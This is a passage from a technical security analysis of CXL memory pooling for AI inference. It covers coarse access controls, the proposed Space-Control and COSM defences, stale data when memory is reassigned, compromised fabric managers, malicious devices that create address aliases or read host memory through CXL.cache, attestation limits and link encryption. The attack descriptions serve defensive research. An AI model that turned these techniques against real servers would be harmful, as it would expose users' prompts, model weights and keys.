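The smallest piece of memory that an operator can assign depends on the mechanism. Since CXL 2.0, devices have stated their capacities and partitions in multiples of 256 MB, according to a comment in OpenBMC's copy of the Linux driver. With global fabric-attached memory, Stark and colleagues found that the fabric manager can hide individual blocks as small as 64 MB within a host's range.

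Conversation caches are often smaller than that. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama model described earlier, each token takes 320 KiB, so a cache entry for 100 tokens takes

100 × 320 KiB = 32,000 KiB ≈ 31 MiB

or about half of a 64 MB block. An operator can give each entry its own block and waste the other half. A 1 TiB pool would then hold 16,384 entries, compared with about 33,500 if they were packed tightly. Or the operator can put two users' entries in one block, and any host with access to the block can read both.

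With 256 MB units, one block holds about 800 tokens. Serving software may divide a cache into much smaller pieces so that different conversations can reuse them. At 16 tokens per piece, each takes 5 MiB, and a 64 MB block holds about a dozen. But the cache for a full-length conversation takes 40 GiB and fills 640 blocks of 64 MiB, so rounding up wastes almost nothing. Model weights are larger still, so block size hardly matters for them.

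The number of separate ranges is also limited. Each host can have 16 regions on a multi-headed device under version 3.0, and each host or accelerator can have eight on global fabric-attached memory. In an example from Stark and colleagues, a host and an accelerator use 10 GiB of this memory, and each can access 6 GiB, including 2 GiB that they share. That is easy to set up, but granting a host 500 cache entries scattered across the pool is much harder, because the host would need a few large ranges with many holes in them. It is simpler to give every server the whole pool, as Alibaba does in *Beluga*.

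### What has changed since version 3.0

Stark and colleagues also found no mention of virtualisation in the 3.0 specification, so CXL treats a host that runs virtual machines for ten customers as a single party. Their criticisms of device-to-device access and the missing interface for requesting access, described earlier, also concern version 3.0.

The concern about devices matters especially for AI, where GPUs already exchange data directly with disks, network adapters and one another. Amazon's cloud gives each customer whole GPUs and control of the GPU driver. If such a GPU could send requests to other devices over CXL, the operator would have to treat it as potentially hostile. PCIe can block traffic between particular devices or translate their addresses, but Stark and colleagues consider these features as coarse as CXL's own controls.

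| Criticism of version 3.0 | What later versions added | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Few, large ranges | 3.1: 32 extra bits of metadata for each cache line | No standard check that uses these bits to separate programs |
| No notion of virtual machines | 3.1: TSP, for confidential virtual machines | Ordinary virtual machines; memory that several hosts share |
| Weak protection between devices | 3.1: a second way for devices to reach each other's memory; 3.2 errata: restrictions on some uses of the first | Protection still depends largely on the system's designer |
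| No way for hosts to request access | 3.1: standard commands for managing fabric switches | The fabric manager sends these commands; hosts still ask for memory through other software |

The extra metadata could help with the first problem, since it "may be used for access control", according to the CXL Consortium's *CXL 3.1 White Paper* (2023). For example, a device could store a customer number with every 64 bytes and compare it with the requester's number. But the requester's number would have to come from hardware that the customer can't manipulate, and the white paper leaves such choices to designers.

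CXL 3.0 allowed devices to access each other directly through a PCIe feature called Unordered I/O, and CXL 3.1 added a route over CXL.mem, according to the CXL Consortium's *CXL Q1 2025 Webinar Presentation* (2025). The Consortium's *Errata for the Compute Express Link Specification Revision 3.2* (2025) lists new restrictions on using Unordered I/O between hosts.

Neither of the two latest versions, CXL 3.2 and 4.0, appears to make access control finer. StorageNewsletter's list of security changes in 3.2 covers TSP, link encryption and metadata storage. Benavides and Wagh describe no new way in 4.0 to divide memory among hosts or programs. The criticism of large ranges therefore still holds, while TSP partly addresses the criticism about virtual machines.

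### Why one authorised process can expose the others

The switch or memory device can identify which host a request came from, but not which process. Servers can label requests by process when a device such as a network card makes them, but this label doesn't apply to a processor's own reads and writes.

Suppose a host runs a language model, a monitoring agent and a program that collects logs, and only the model needs the shared cache. Once the fabric manager admits the host, requests from all three programs would be indistinguishable to the pool. The operating system has to block the other two programs' access by not mapping the cache in their page tables. An attacker who breaks into the monitoring agent and then takes over the operating system can add the cache to the agent's page tables.

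An attacker can sometimes reach shared CXL memory without attacking the operating system. Linux can present this memory as a device file, which programs open and map directly. *CXL-ClusterSim* uses this method because the operating system would otherwise zero the memory before handing it out, destroying the shared data. The file's permissions then control access. If the monitoring agent runs under an account that can open the file, it can map the whole region.

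### Space-Control

*Space-Control* (Goswami, Peisert and colleagues, 2026) proposes new processor hardware that would identify the process behind each request. The paper assumes a cluster where many users run programs directly on each server, without virtual machines, and where the attacker may control a server's operating system.

1. A program asks a new hardware unit on its server for a label, which is a number from a set of 127. It then writes a request for a range of shared memory into a reserved part of the pool.
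2. The fabric manager decides whether to approve the request. If it does, it adds the range to a permission table in the pool and issues a code that ties the range to the program.
3. Whenever the processor switches to that program, the hardware unit computes a second code from the program's label and the address of its page table. It checks this against the fabric manager's code.
4. If the check succeeds, the processor adds the label to the unused top bits of every physical address that the program requests.
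5. A permission checker, placed after the processor's last cache, looks up the address and label in the table. A write waits until the answer arrives. A read goes out immediately, but the checker holds back the data until it has confirmed the permission.

Both codes are message authentication codes (MACs), which only someone with the secret key can compute:

fabric manager's code = MAC(manager's key; host, label, page table, range)

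server's code = MAC(server's key; page table, label, counter)

Including the page table's address stops the operating system from giving a trusted program's label to another program. The counter changes at every switch, so an attacker can't reuse an old code. However, the published formulas leave unclear how to compare the two codes. The codes use different keys and inputs, so they would not match even for a legitimate program. A working version would need a more precise rule.

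Protecting the pool alone is not enough, because programs copy data from it into the server's local memory. Space-Control therefore encrypts a trusted program's pages there. A hostile operating system could still overwrite those pages but could not read them.

#### How large the permission table is

A simple design would store a permission for every combination of page, host and process. For 1 TiB of memory in 4 KiB pages, with 256 hosts, 128 processes on each, and two bits for reading and writing, the calculation is

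pages = 2^40 ÷ 2^12 = 2^28

table = 2^28 pages × 2^8 hosts × 2^7 processes × 2 bits = 2^44 bits = 2 TiB

The table would be twice as large as the memory it protects. Space-Control instead stores one 64-byte entry for each range. In the worst case, every 4 KiB page needs its own entry, so the table takes up 1.56% of the memory (64 ÷ 4,096), or 16 GiB for 1 TiB.

An entry has 512 bits, too few to give one to each of the 32,385 possible pairs of 255 hosts and 127 processes per host, so it records hosts and process labels separately. Suppose it admits process 7 on host A and process 9 on host B. If host B also has a trusted process 7 that works on something else, the entry alone can't exclude it. The fabric manager's code, which identifies both the host and the range, would have to do so.

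#### What the simulations measured

Goswami and colleagues simulated Space-Control, which nobody has built in hardware, using *CXL-ClusterSim*. They ran graph-analysis programs on up to eight simulated hosts with 16 GiB of shared memory, and compared each run with the same system without permission checks.

| Permission table | Cache for permissions | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| One entry for all shared memory, one host | None | 7.3% on average |
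| One entry for all shared memory, eight hosts | None | 12.1% on average |
| One entry for every 4 KiB page | None | From 5.7% to 3.8 times the original time, depending on the program |
| One entry for every 4 KiB page | 16 KiB | 3.3% |

The headline 3.3% figure depends on the cache. Without it, each access to a fragmented table can require a search through many entries, which most slows programs with scattered memory accesses. Even a 2 KiB cache answered 99.9% of lookups, because searches repeatedly read the same few entries. Reading weights or a conversation cache is mostly sequential, so its overhead would probably be near the low end, but the team did not test any AI workloads. They also simulated only eight hosts, far fewer than the 255 the design allows.

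#### What it leaves out

Space-Control does not address physical attacks or side channels, which leak information through timing or contention. It assumes that the CXL hardware works correctly and keeps the memory available. It also offers no protection if an attacker takes over a program that has legitimate access.

For AI systems, the most serious gap is that the design does not cover GPUs. The permission checker is in the processor, and Goswami and colleagues assume that only processors access the shared memory. In several of the AI systems described earlier, GPUs copy weights or caches directly from the pool, so their requests would need a similar check elsewhere.

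Withdrawing a permission also takes a moment, because after the fabric manager changes the table, CXL's back-invalidation messages must remove old copies from the hosts' permission caches. An access already under way can still succeed during this delay, which lasts for up to two messages. Most existing hardware doesn't support back-invalidation between hosts, so operators couldn't add Space-Control to today's pools even if processors included the checker.

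### Checks in the memory device

A check inside the memory device has an advantage over one in each processor, because a host can't avoid it by using different hardware. Sundaravarathan, Reisslein and colleagues describe such a design, developed by a team from Arizona State University and Intel, in *Extended Description of Controlled Shared Memory (COSM) Isolation*. They start by observing that CXL's existing controls let any host with access to a shared region both read and write it.

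COSM gives the device's memory controller a table of which hosts may read and which may write each region. A second stage can inspect the data itself and block or delete some of it. For shared weights, the table might look like this:

| Host | Read weights | Write weights |
|---|---|---|
| Server that loads new models | Yes | Yes |
| Inference servers | Yes | No |
| Other servers | No | No |

An attacker who took over an inference server could then still copy the weights but couldn't alter them for everyone else. That would be considerably safer than a shared region that every host can write to. It would help less with conversation caches, since every inference server needs to write to those.

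Sundaravarathan and colleagues built a prototype with an FPGA, a chip that engineers can reconfigure, and measured the speed of real transfers between hosts, which gives more direct evidence than a simulation. They say that COSM could also separate programs or virtual machines on one host, but the prototype separates only hosts. To separate programs on the same host, the device would need a trustworthy label for each process. Space-Control tries to provide such labels, so the two designs could complement each other.

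### Capabilities

Stark and colleagues favour a different approach, in which programs hold capabilities, which are unforgeable tokens that grant certain rights to a resource. The holder can make a weaker version, such as one that covers less memory or allows only reading, and pass it on. This would suit small cache entries, because rights could cover any range and no central manager would have to approve each transfer.

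CHERI, a processor design, already works this way within a single machine. It replaces ordinary pointers with capabilities, which specify the addresses a program may use in regions as small as tens of bytes. The hardware marks valid capabilities with hidden tag bits. Extending CHERI to a memory pool is difficult because every host would have to protect the tags. Stark and colleagues conclude that this could work only if all the hosts are trustworthy.

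Goswami and colleagues object to CHERI because programs would need rewriting and because tracking its capabilities for 256 hosts would take 12.5% more storage. The storage objection is hard to assess because their formula, one bit per host for every 16 bytes, gives 32 bytes of tags for every 16 bytes of data, or 200%. If all hosts shared one tag bit per 16 bytes, the overhead would be under 1%.

For hosts that don't trust one another, Stark and colleagues suggest tokens modelled on macaroons, a method from web security. The memory device keeps a secret key and creates a token by hashing the key with a description of the memory. Anyone who holds the token can add a restriction:

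first signature = hash(secret key, description)

next signature = hash(previous signature, new restriction)

Suppose a device gives host A a token for a 1 GiB region. Host A adds the restrictions "only this 31 MiB" and "read only", then passes the token to host B. When B uses it, the device recomputes the token's signature from its secret key and checks that the two match. B can't remove a restriction because it would need the earlier signature, which it can't recover from the hash. The device can cancel every token in a group by discarding the key.

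The idea fits the mismatch in sizes well, and it would relieve the fabric manager of routine decisions. But its overhead is unknown. A memory device answers a request in a few hundred nanoseconds, which is too little time to recompute a chain of hashes, so it would have to cache the result. In 2023, Stark and colleagues knew of no low-level hardware or software that had adopted such tokens, and they presented the idea as a research topic.

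| Design | Where the check happens | Smallest unit | Separates processes? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CXL's own controls | Switch or memory device | 64 MB or more | No | Part of the standard |
| Space-Control | Each host's processor | 4 KiB | Yes | Simulation |
| COSM | Memory device | A region | Not in the prototype | FPGA prototype |
| CHERI | Each host's processor | Tens of bytes | Yes, and parts of one program | Works on single machines |
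| Macaroon-style tokens | Memory device | Any range | Yes, if programs keep tokens secret | Proposal |

### When a block moves to another host

Old data can leak each time an operator moves pooled memory between hosts. For example, a block of a dynamic capacity device may still hold host A's conversation caches when the operator gives it to host B.

The fabric manager sends a release command to the device, which notifies host A. The host's operating system should stop using the block and then confirm the release. Until it confirms, the block stays on A's extent list. Ni (2024) wrote code that simulates these commands in QEMU, a program that imitates computer hardware. Reviewing that code, Jonathan Cameron of Huawei explained that there is no limit on how long a host can take to respond to a change in capacity.

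A hostile or broken host might never confirm, so the command has a forced option that removes the host's access immediately. *hw/cxl*, a later QEMU patch, includes this option in its version of the CXL 3.2 command. Cameron warned that forced removal sometimes crashes the operating system and said it is meant for hosts that have already crashed. An operator would probably accept that risk to contain a compromised server, but couldn't accept it when moving memory quickly between healthy ones.

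#### Old data in processor caches

Host A's processor may still have parts of the block in its caches, and it will eventually try to write any changes back to the device. A's operating system therefore needs to write back and drop the cached data before it confirms the release. The device should then remove A's access before anyone clears the block. If the block is cleared first, a late write from A could put part of a conversation back into memory that the operator believed was empty.

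Cached data can also cause errors when a host is given memory again. If A later receives a different block at the same physical address, its processor might use an old value from its cache instead of reading the device. A model could then load a mixture of old and new data. To avoid this, Linux deals with the processor's caches when it activates a CXL region, according to *sysfs bus cxl*, part of the kernel's documentation.

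#### Old data in the device

Releasing a block does not by itself erase it. The release command has a "sanitize on release" flag, which tells the device to make all the old data permanently unavailable. Cameron, quoting the standard, noted that changing an encryption key isn't enough to satisfy this flag. But the fabric manager can leave the flag unset, in which case the command doesn't tell the device to clear anything.

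The next host, B, often provides a second safeguard. When Linux manages CXL memory as ordinary memory, it fills pages with zeros before giving them to programs. This protects host A's data from B's ordinary programs, but not from someone who controls B's operating system. When Linux instead presents the memory as a device file, it leaves the contents in place by design, so a program on B could read whatever A left behind. One 256 MiB block could contain about 800 tokens of conversation, and Luo and colleagues' experiments showed how much of that text an attacker could recover.

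The standard also has a command to erase an entire device, and Linux has supported that command since version 6.5. The command works only when the device isn't serving any host addresses, so it suits a card that the operator is about to sell or reuse elsewhere. It would be of little use for a pool with 15 other hosts still running.

Clearing a single block takes little time. At the 48 GB/s that Meta measured for its expander, a host could overwrite 256 MiB in about 6 milliseconds and 256 GiB in about 6 seconds. The device might do it faster internally. An operator would notice the delay if it moved large amounts of memory every few seconds, but not if it did so every hour.

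### What a compromised fabric manager could do

According to *CXL Fabric Management* (Haché, 2022), a fabric manager can be software running on one of the hosts. An attacker who broke into that host could gain control of the whole pool.

Such an attacker could steal data without taking a block away from its owner. The command for adding dynamic capacity includes an option called "enable shared access", which makes memory that one host already uses, identified by a tag, available to another. In Cameron's description, the new host can accept or reject the offer, but the existing host has no part in the exchange. On a device that supports sharing, an attacker could use this option to give a host they control access to the model's weights. The original servers would keep running normally, so an operator who looked only for failures or missing memory would see nothing wrong.

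An attacker could use the same authority for sabotage, crashing several servers at once with a forced release or slowing down selected hosts through the fabric manager's control over service quality. Haché also lists commands for updating the firmware of switches and memory devices. If a device accepted a malicious update, the attacker could keep control of it after the operator had repaired the fabric manager. Many of these functions are optional, so the damage would vary between products.

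Space-Control would not contain an attacker who controlled the fabric manager, because the fabric manager has the secret key and approves every entry in the permission table. The attacker could therefore authorise their own programs. Macaroon-style tokens would reduce the danger if the memory device created them itself, although the attacker might still be able to replace the device's firmware through the fabric manager.

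How well the commands are protected depends on how they are sent. DMTF, an industry group that writes standards for managing computers, published the *CXL Fabric Manager API over MCTP Binding Specification* (2021), which defines how to carry the commands over MCTP. Management chips use this protocol to communicate with other components. The specification leaves the meaning of the commands to the CXL standard. It sets the integrity-check bit to zero, includes no check for the message as a whole, and defines no way for a device to confirm who sent a command. An operator that uses this format alone must keep attackers off the management connection or add authentication at another layer.

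Authenticating commands would stop an outsider from impersonating the fabric manager, but it wouldn't stop the real fabric manager from carrying out a malicious request. Cameron expects the fabric manager to act on requests from software such as Kubernetes, so an attacker with an administrator's Kubernetes password might gain access to a block of memory using only valid commands.

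## What can a malicious or faulty CXL device do?

Even when every switch table and decoder is correct, a host depends on the memory device to access the right cells. The host sends an address and gets 64 bytes back, and nothing in the reply identifies the cells they came from.

The host sees only what the device declares in its registers, mainly the size of its memory and whether that memory is ready. It can't inspect the logic inside the device that converts each address to a position on the memory chips. For a bachelor's thesis at the University of Lübeck, *Analyzing the security implications of the CXL.mem protocol*, Boje (2025) built a device that does this conversion incorrectly, to test whether a host would detect the error.

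Hosts do detect some faults. While Boje was setting up the device, a design file connected the memory signals to the wrong pins, and the memory failed to start. Linux recognised the card, waited 60 seconds for its memory, and then reported an error. Linux could detect the fault only because the card's status register correctly showed the memory as inactive.

### One ignored address bit

Boje used an FPGA card with two 8 GiB memory modules, attached to an Intel server. Once the pins were right, the card worked as a normal 16 GiB memory device, with an average read time of 421 nanoseconds compared with 166 for the server's own memory. Boje then changed the design so that it always set the top bit of the address to zero just before the memory controller:

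cell = offset mod 8 GiB

Here the offset is the position within the card's 16 GiB, and "mod" means the remainder after division. Offsets of 1 GiB and 9 GiB now led to the same cell. This is aliasing, where two seemingly separate addresses lead to the same physical memory.

A test program wrote a pattern to the lower half of the memory and checked whether it appeared in the upper half, then did the reverse with a different pattern. An error in the table means the pattern did not appear, so zero errors means complete aliasing.

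| Test | Errors, lower to upper half | Errors, upper to lower half |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier run, before the aliasing worked | 67,108,864 | 67,108,864 |
| Aliasing on, first program | 14,027 | 16,524 |
| Aliasing on, caches flushed | 0 | 0 |

Boje attributes the errors in the second row to the processor's caches. The processor treats the two addresses as unrelated, so a new value written to one can stay in the cache while a read from the other fetches the old value from the device. The first program also wrote only 8 bytes of each 64-byte cache line. A second program wrote whole lines and flushed both halves from the caches before checking, and found no errors in several runs.

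An attacker who read a victim's memory through an alias would face the same delay. The delay would matter little for model weights or a paused conversation that takes up many gigabytes, because this server's processor has only 30 MB of shared cache.

The server froze when Linux used the whole card as ordinary memory and filled more than about 8 GiB of it. The kernel had placed different pages in the same memory cells, so writing to one page overwrote another, and some of the overwritten data was the kernel's own record of free memory. Boje therefore ran the tests with the card presented as a device file. Linux could still use the card as ordinary memory if Boje enabled only the lower half.

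Because of these workarounds, Boje assumes an attacker who both controls the device and administers the host. This limits what the experiment proves about attacks, since an administrator can already read the memory of every ordinary program on the server and gains little from the alias. The alias would be more useful against a confidential virtual machine, or in a pool where the two halves belong to different hosts. Boje tested one host with unencrypted memory and no virtual machines.

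#### What Boje expects but did not test

In a pool, host A might keep conversation caches in the lower half while host B owns the upper half. An attacker who controlled B could read A's conversations through B's half, writing nothing there to avoid corrupting A's data. B would use only addresses that the fabric manager had assigned to it.

A malicious device could alter the data it stores without an alias, but an alias would help it steal that data. This is because a memory card may have no network connection of its own, and an accomplice on another host could use the alias to copy the data out.

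Boje also suggests that a device could behave correctly at first and switch on aliasing later, perhaps through a hidden register or a firmware update. It could then redirect only a few chosen ranges, which would avoid most crashes and be much harder to detect. This seems feasible, since logic that ignores a bit permanently could also ignore it on command. But nobody has demonstrated it on CXL, and an attacker would still need to learn which addresses held anything valuable.

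### Aliases in ordinary memory

Attacks on ordinary DRAM have used aliases to defeat memory encryption. A processor protects a confidential virtual machine by encrypting its memory and blocking other software from using its addresses. An alias is a second address for the same memory cells, and the processor doesn't block access through it. An attacker can copy encrypted data through the alias, wait for the program to change the data, and then write the old copy back. The processor decrypts the old copy and treats it as current.

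Newer processors are more exposed to this kind of replay because their designers weakened the encryption so it could protect larger memories, according to *When Memory Lies*, a talk by the researchers behind the first of these attacks.

In *BadRAM*, De Meulemeester, Wilke and colleagues (2025) created aliases by changing the size recorded in a chip on a memory module. The processor then used address bits that the module ignored, much as Boje's card ignores one. With about $10 of equipment, they broke AMD SEV-SNP's attestation, which a confidential virtual machine uses to prove that it is genuine.

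Attackers can sometimes carry out the attack without opening the server. AMD's *Undermining Integrity Features of SEV-SNP with Memory Aliasing* also lists attackers who have full software privileges on a machine with a non-compliant module, and attackers who control the mechanism for updating the machine's firmware.

Intel and AMD responded by checking for aliases at start-up. The same team then built Battering RAM, a small circuit board that sits between the processor and a DDR4 memory module. KU Leuven, where some of the researchers work, puts its cost at under 50 euros. The board passes signals through unchanged while the server starts. Later, the attacker flips a switch and the board redirects protected addresses, according to the researchers, quoted in The Hacker News (2025).

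In a conference abstract reposted by cysecstream (2026), the researchers report that they could read and write unencrypted data in memory protected by Intel's SGX. They also report extracting an SGX attestation key and bypassing attestation on fully updated SEV-SNP systems. Intel (2025) noted that the attack requires direct access to the hardware. AMD said in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* that it would not release a fix because it does not claim that SEV-SNP stops such attacks.

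With CXL too, a processor that checks only addresses can't protect data if a device maps two addresses to the same cells. The methods for creating these aliases are harder to use against CXL, however. Rewriting the size chip on a module inside a CXL card would give the wrong size to the card's controller instead of the processor, and Battering RAM depends on DDR4 wiring and doesn't work with DDR5. An attacker who controls the CXL device's own logic needs neither method and can create aliases with any type of memory.

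The results against encryption don't necessarily carry over either. Boje did not try to read or replay encrypted data, and Intel's technology for confidential virtual machines, TDX, did not support CXL memory at the time.

### Accelerators that can read host memory

A memory device normally responds to requests from hosts. An accelerator with CXL.cache can also send its own requests to access the host's memory. It can read a cache line with or without keeping a copy, write to it, or take exclusive ownership of it, which invalidates the host's cached copies.

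The protocol gives such a device a great deal of freedom because its requests carry host physical addresses. A well-behaved accelerator gets these addresses as follows:

1. A program gives the accelerator a virtual address.
2. The accelerator asks the host to translate it, using CXL.io. The IOMMU can refuse at this point if the accelerator has no right to the memory.
3. The accelerator puts the resulting physical address in a CXL.cache request. The host carries out the request without asking the IOMMU again.

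A malicious accelerator can skip the first two steps and make up a physical address. Dörfling (2025) tested this with the same model of FPGA card in *Analyzing the security implications of the CXL.cache protocol*, another Lübeck bachelor's thesis. The card could read arbitrary host memory even with the IOMMU in strict mode. On an AI server, that could include weights, users' prompts and encryption keys belonging to every customer on the machine.

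The host's Device Trust Level setting can allow CXL.cache requests to all memory, allow them only to memory on CXL devices, or reject them all. Both restrictive levels blocked access to host memory in Dörfling's tests. But the setting applies to every CXL device on the server, so an operator can't trust one accelerator without trusting the others. Dörfling concludes that cloud customers who share a server can't safely be given control of CXL.cache devices.

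An ordinary memory card might also be able to use this permission if someone tampered with it. CXL.cache and CXL.mem share parts of the link, so Dörfling expects, but did not test, that such a card could send CXL.cache requests. A card that an operator bought only to hold old conversations could then read the server's main memory.

#### Abusing cache coherence

Coherence depends on every participant following the rules about who holds the current copy of the data. Dörfling showed that a device can cause trouble even with valid requests. The device repeatedly took ownership of a cache line, which forced a program on the host to keep refetching it. This would slow the program down, although Dörfling counted cache misses and didn't measure the slowdown.

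The card could also write directly into the processor's shared cache. Intel normally limits devices to two of the places where the cache can store a given line, in each of its sections. With 16 sections, about 32 writes should then have pushed out a chosen line. It took about 230, close to the 240 expected if the card could use all 15 places. A malicious device could therefore displace much more of the host's cached data than Intel's limit suggests. (Dörfling didn't check separately that the limit worked for ordinary devices.)

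Dörfling also found that the time a read takes reveals whether the data is in the processor's caches or in main memory. In principle, a device could use this to monitor another program, but a device that can read all of the host's memory rarely needs to.

A device could monitor a program more directly by taking ownership of a cache line and waiting for the program to use it. The host then has to contact the device, and the type of message reveals whether the program is reading or writing. Dörfling describes this method but did not test it, because it requires changes to Intel's controller design.

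A device that breaks the protocol's rules could do more damage. If it holds the only current copy of a line, the host must request the data from it. The device could return a false value or fail to respond, leaving the processor waiting. The protocol's design implies that these attacks are possible, but Dörfling did not test them. The server did crash once by accident, when the card tried to read an address belonging to another device's configuration registers. The kernel log contained no error message.

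In December 2025, Dörfling knew of no commercial CXL.cache devices other than FPGA accelerators. The risk therefore comes mostly from accelerators that AI operators might buy later. Dörfling suggests that processors should have a table of permitted memory ranges for each CXL port, which would let an operator give an accelerator access to only one model's memory.

### How a bad device gets into a server

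An attacker could alter much more in a CXL device than in an ordinary memory module. Boje lists the controller's protocol logic, its address decoding and firmware that manufacturers can update, and notes that some devices also contain small processors. Large manufacturers, start-ups and cloud companies all design these devices, often with components from other firms. Someone could introduce a malicious change at any of these companies, or through an update after the operator has installed the device.

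Dörfling found a weakness in one of these supply chains. Intel supplies its CXL controller design for FPGAs in encrypted files, but the software that builds the final design has to decrypt them. Dörfling extracted the keys from that software. Because the encryption is symmetric, someone with the keys could also change the controller and encrypt it again, so successful decryption doesn't prove that a file came from Intel. The thesis leaves out the details because Dörfling was still discussing the problem with Intel. There is no evidence that anyone has used this weakness to tamper with a product.

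### What attestation proves

The standard reply to a suspect device is to make it prove its identity and report its firmware. CXL uses SPDM for this, as GVL explains on the CXL Consortium's blog. SPDM is a protocol from DMTF, the industry group that also published the fabric manager's message format. A typical exchange goes like this:

1. During production, the manufacturer gives the device a private key and a certificate for the matching public key.
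2. When the server starts, the host and the device agree on a protocol version and on cryptographic algorithms.
3. The host sends a random number. The device signs it together with a record of the conversation, and the host checks the signature against the certificate.
4. The host asks for measurements, such as a hash of the firmware, and the device returns them, ideally with another signature.
5. The host compares the measurements with values it considers good.

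They can then agree on session keys, which CXL also needs for encrypting the link.

The random number stops an attacker from replaying an old answer. If the private key is still secret, the answer also proves that it came from a device the manufacturer certified. The host doesn't prove its own identity unless the device requests mutual authentication.

The measurements are harder to interpret because SPDM doesn't specify what they contain. According to Cremers, Dax and Naska's *Formal Analysis of SPDM*, a measurement may be a hash of the device's state, a software version or anything else the manufacturer chooses, and signing it is optional. If a card reports only a hash of its firmware, an attacker could alter a table that maps addresses to memory cells without changing the measurement. The host also has to trust the code that takes the measurement, since malicious firmware could report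 the original firmware's hash.

A certified device can still have a flawed design. If a manufacturer sold a card that ignored the same address bit as Boje's, whether by mistake or through sabotage, the card would pass attestation because its certificate would be genuine and its firmware hash would match the published value. Attestation can establish that the card is the product the manufacturer approved, but not that it maps addresses correctly. Boje suggests manufacturers could check the mapping with formal verification during design.

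#### How secure SPDM itself is

Cremers and colleagues published the first formal analysis of SPDM in 2023. The only earlier public security analysis was a three-page section in a DMTF white paper, even though SPDM allows more complicated message sequences than TLS 1.3, which secures web traffic. The team used Tamarin, a program that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for attacks and can prove that none exist. They proved several core properties of version 1.2.1 under specific assumptions about the attacker.

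A second analysis, *Breaking and Provably Restoring Authentication* (2025), modelled the whole SPDM protocol, including how its key-exchange methods interact. It found cross-protocol attacks, which defeat authentication by combining messages from different parts of SPDM, and proved a corrected version secure. Parts of a protocol that look safe separately can therefore fail when a device supports them together. An operator should disable key-exchange methods it doesn't use and check that its devices include the correction.

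These proofs cover SPDM 1.2, but the protocol has since reached version 1.4, according to PQShield's *Post-quantum security in platform management*. They also cover only the protocol's design, so a programming error in a device's firmware could still break its security. To reduce that risk, NVIDIA worked with the software company AdaCore to implement part of SPDM 1.1.0 using tools that can prove properties of the code, as AdaCore's *NVIDIA* (2023) describes. Even with these protections, a device could still report a false measurement.

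### Signed updates, locks and alias checks

A device that accepts only firmware signed by its manufacturer would prevent an attacker who had taken over the fabric manager from installing their own firmware, unless the attacker had also stolen the manufacturer's signing key. The device must also refuse to go back to older versions with known flaws, because their signatures are still valid.

CXL devices can also lock part of their configuration. Boje explains that once software sets the lock, nobody can change the registers that hold the base and size of the device's basic memory ranges. That prevents an attacker on the host from moving those ranges later. But Boje's card drops the address bit after decoding the address, so it would behave the same way even with its registers locked.

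An alias check tests the mapping itself. TDX runs one when a server starts, but CXL memory becomes available later than ordinary memory, so an operator would need to check it separately. Boje's test program could serve as a model. The host could find a single ignored address bit by writing a marker at the start of the memory and checking whether it also appears at each power-of-two offset. For a 16 GiB card with 64-byte lines, that takes only 28 comparisons.

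This quick test could miss a more complicated alias. To find any overlap, the host would have to write a different number to every line, flush its caches, and read everything back. This would take about 11 seconds for 256 GB at the 48 GB/s that Meta measured for its expander.

Pools make the check harder, because each host can test only its own part. If host A's memory overlaps with host B's, A could write and read back all its numbers without seeing a problem. To detect the overlap, all the hosts would have to fill their parts with different numbers before any of them started reading. They could do this when the operator first installs the device, but not while it holds live conversations.

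A device that switches on aliasing later would pass all these tests, just as Battering RAM passes the checks at start-up. Repeating the tests would help somewhat, since an operator could test free blocks each time it moves memory between hosts. But it couldn't test blocks in use, where an attacker would most want an alias, because the tests would overwrite their data.

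## Can data be read or altered on the CXL link?

The wires between a host and a memory device run across circuit boards, through connectors and often along a cable. Someone who attaches equipment to an unencrypted link can read and change the data. CXL's link encryption, IDE, prevents them from reading the data and detects changes to it, but in one of its two modes the receiver may use altered data before detecting the change. IDE is optional, so a device can comply with the standard without encrypting anything.

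### An unencrypted link

A probe copies the signals on a link, while an interposer sits in the middle of the connection and can also change them. In the presentation *Compute Express Link (CXL) Link-level Integrity and Data Encryption (CXL IDE)*, Intel engineers Makaram and Harriman (2021) list the attacks that IDE should resist. An attacker might read, modify, inject or replay traffic, or swap a trusted device for an untrusted one. These are the designers' assumptions about attackers, not results from an attack on a working CXL server.

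A probe on a CXL.mem link would pick up commands and addresses as well as data, so an attacker could put the data back in order. When a server loaded a model's weights from the pool, a complete copy would pass the probe within seconds. Recording at that rate takes high-end equipment, but the attacker may not need all the data. Luo and colleagues' collision attack needs only one layer's cache. For a full-length conversation with the 80-layer Llama model, that is 512 MiB of the 40 GiB total.

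An interposer that changes a reply affects only the host that asked for the data. Changing a write does more damage, because the device stores the altered value and returns it to every host that reads it later. The error-checking code in each flit doesn't prevent either change, because an attacker can recalculate it afterward.

### How IDE protects CXL.mem

CXL.cache and CXL.mem share one IDE scheme, which works as follows:

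1. The host checks the device's identity with SPDM, and the two set up an encrypted session over CXL.io.
2. Through that session, the host's software installs the IDE keys. Each direction of the link has its own 256-bit key and its own counter, and both ends hold matching copies.
3. The sender transmits a start message and begins encrypting flits with AES-GCM, a widely used method that combines encryption with an integrity check.
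4. The sender computes a 96-bit message authentication code (MAC) over a group of flits, sends it in a later flit, and increases the counter by one.
5. The receiver computes the code for itself and compares the two.

In simplified form, the sender calculates

encrypted data = data XOR keystream(key, counter)

code = MAC(key; counter, visible header bits, encrypted data)

The keystream is a sequence of bits that looks random to anyone without the key. XORing the data with the keystream flips the data bits wherever the keystream has a 1, and doing the same again restores the original.

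The counter never crosses the link. If an attacker records a group of flits and resends it later, the receiver checks it using the current counter value, so the code doesn't match. A counter value must never repeat under the same key, because two groups would then be encrypted with the same keystream and an attacker could compare them to learn about the data. The counter has 64 bits, enough for about 3,000 years of the smallest groups at 64 GB/s. Restarting IDE with old keys could also repeat values, so the receiver treats a restart without new keys as a security error, according to the CXL Consortium's *Max Inband Error.Poison flits between two protocol flits* (2025), a change to the CXL 3.2 specification.

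IDE leaves some information visible. In the CXL 2.0 scheme, it protects 32 bits of each flit header against changes but does not encrypt them, and it does not protect control messages. An observer can also see when traffic crosses the link. IDE encrypts the addresses in CXL.mem requests along with the data. However, CXL.io follows PCIe's version of IDE, which leaves packet headers readable, so a probe could reveal which addresses a device reads or writes by direct memory access.

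#### Turning it on, and off

The operator has to make sure that IDE is running. CXL.io and CXL.mem have separate, optional IDE capabilities, as Makaram and Harriman explain in *Questions from the “Compute Express Link (CXL) Link-level Integrity and Data Encryption” Webinar*. They expect hosts and devices that need encryption to check for IDE before handling secrets, and to stop if it fails. Otherwise, an attacker who prevented the two ends from setting up IDE could leave them exchanging unencrypted data.

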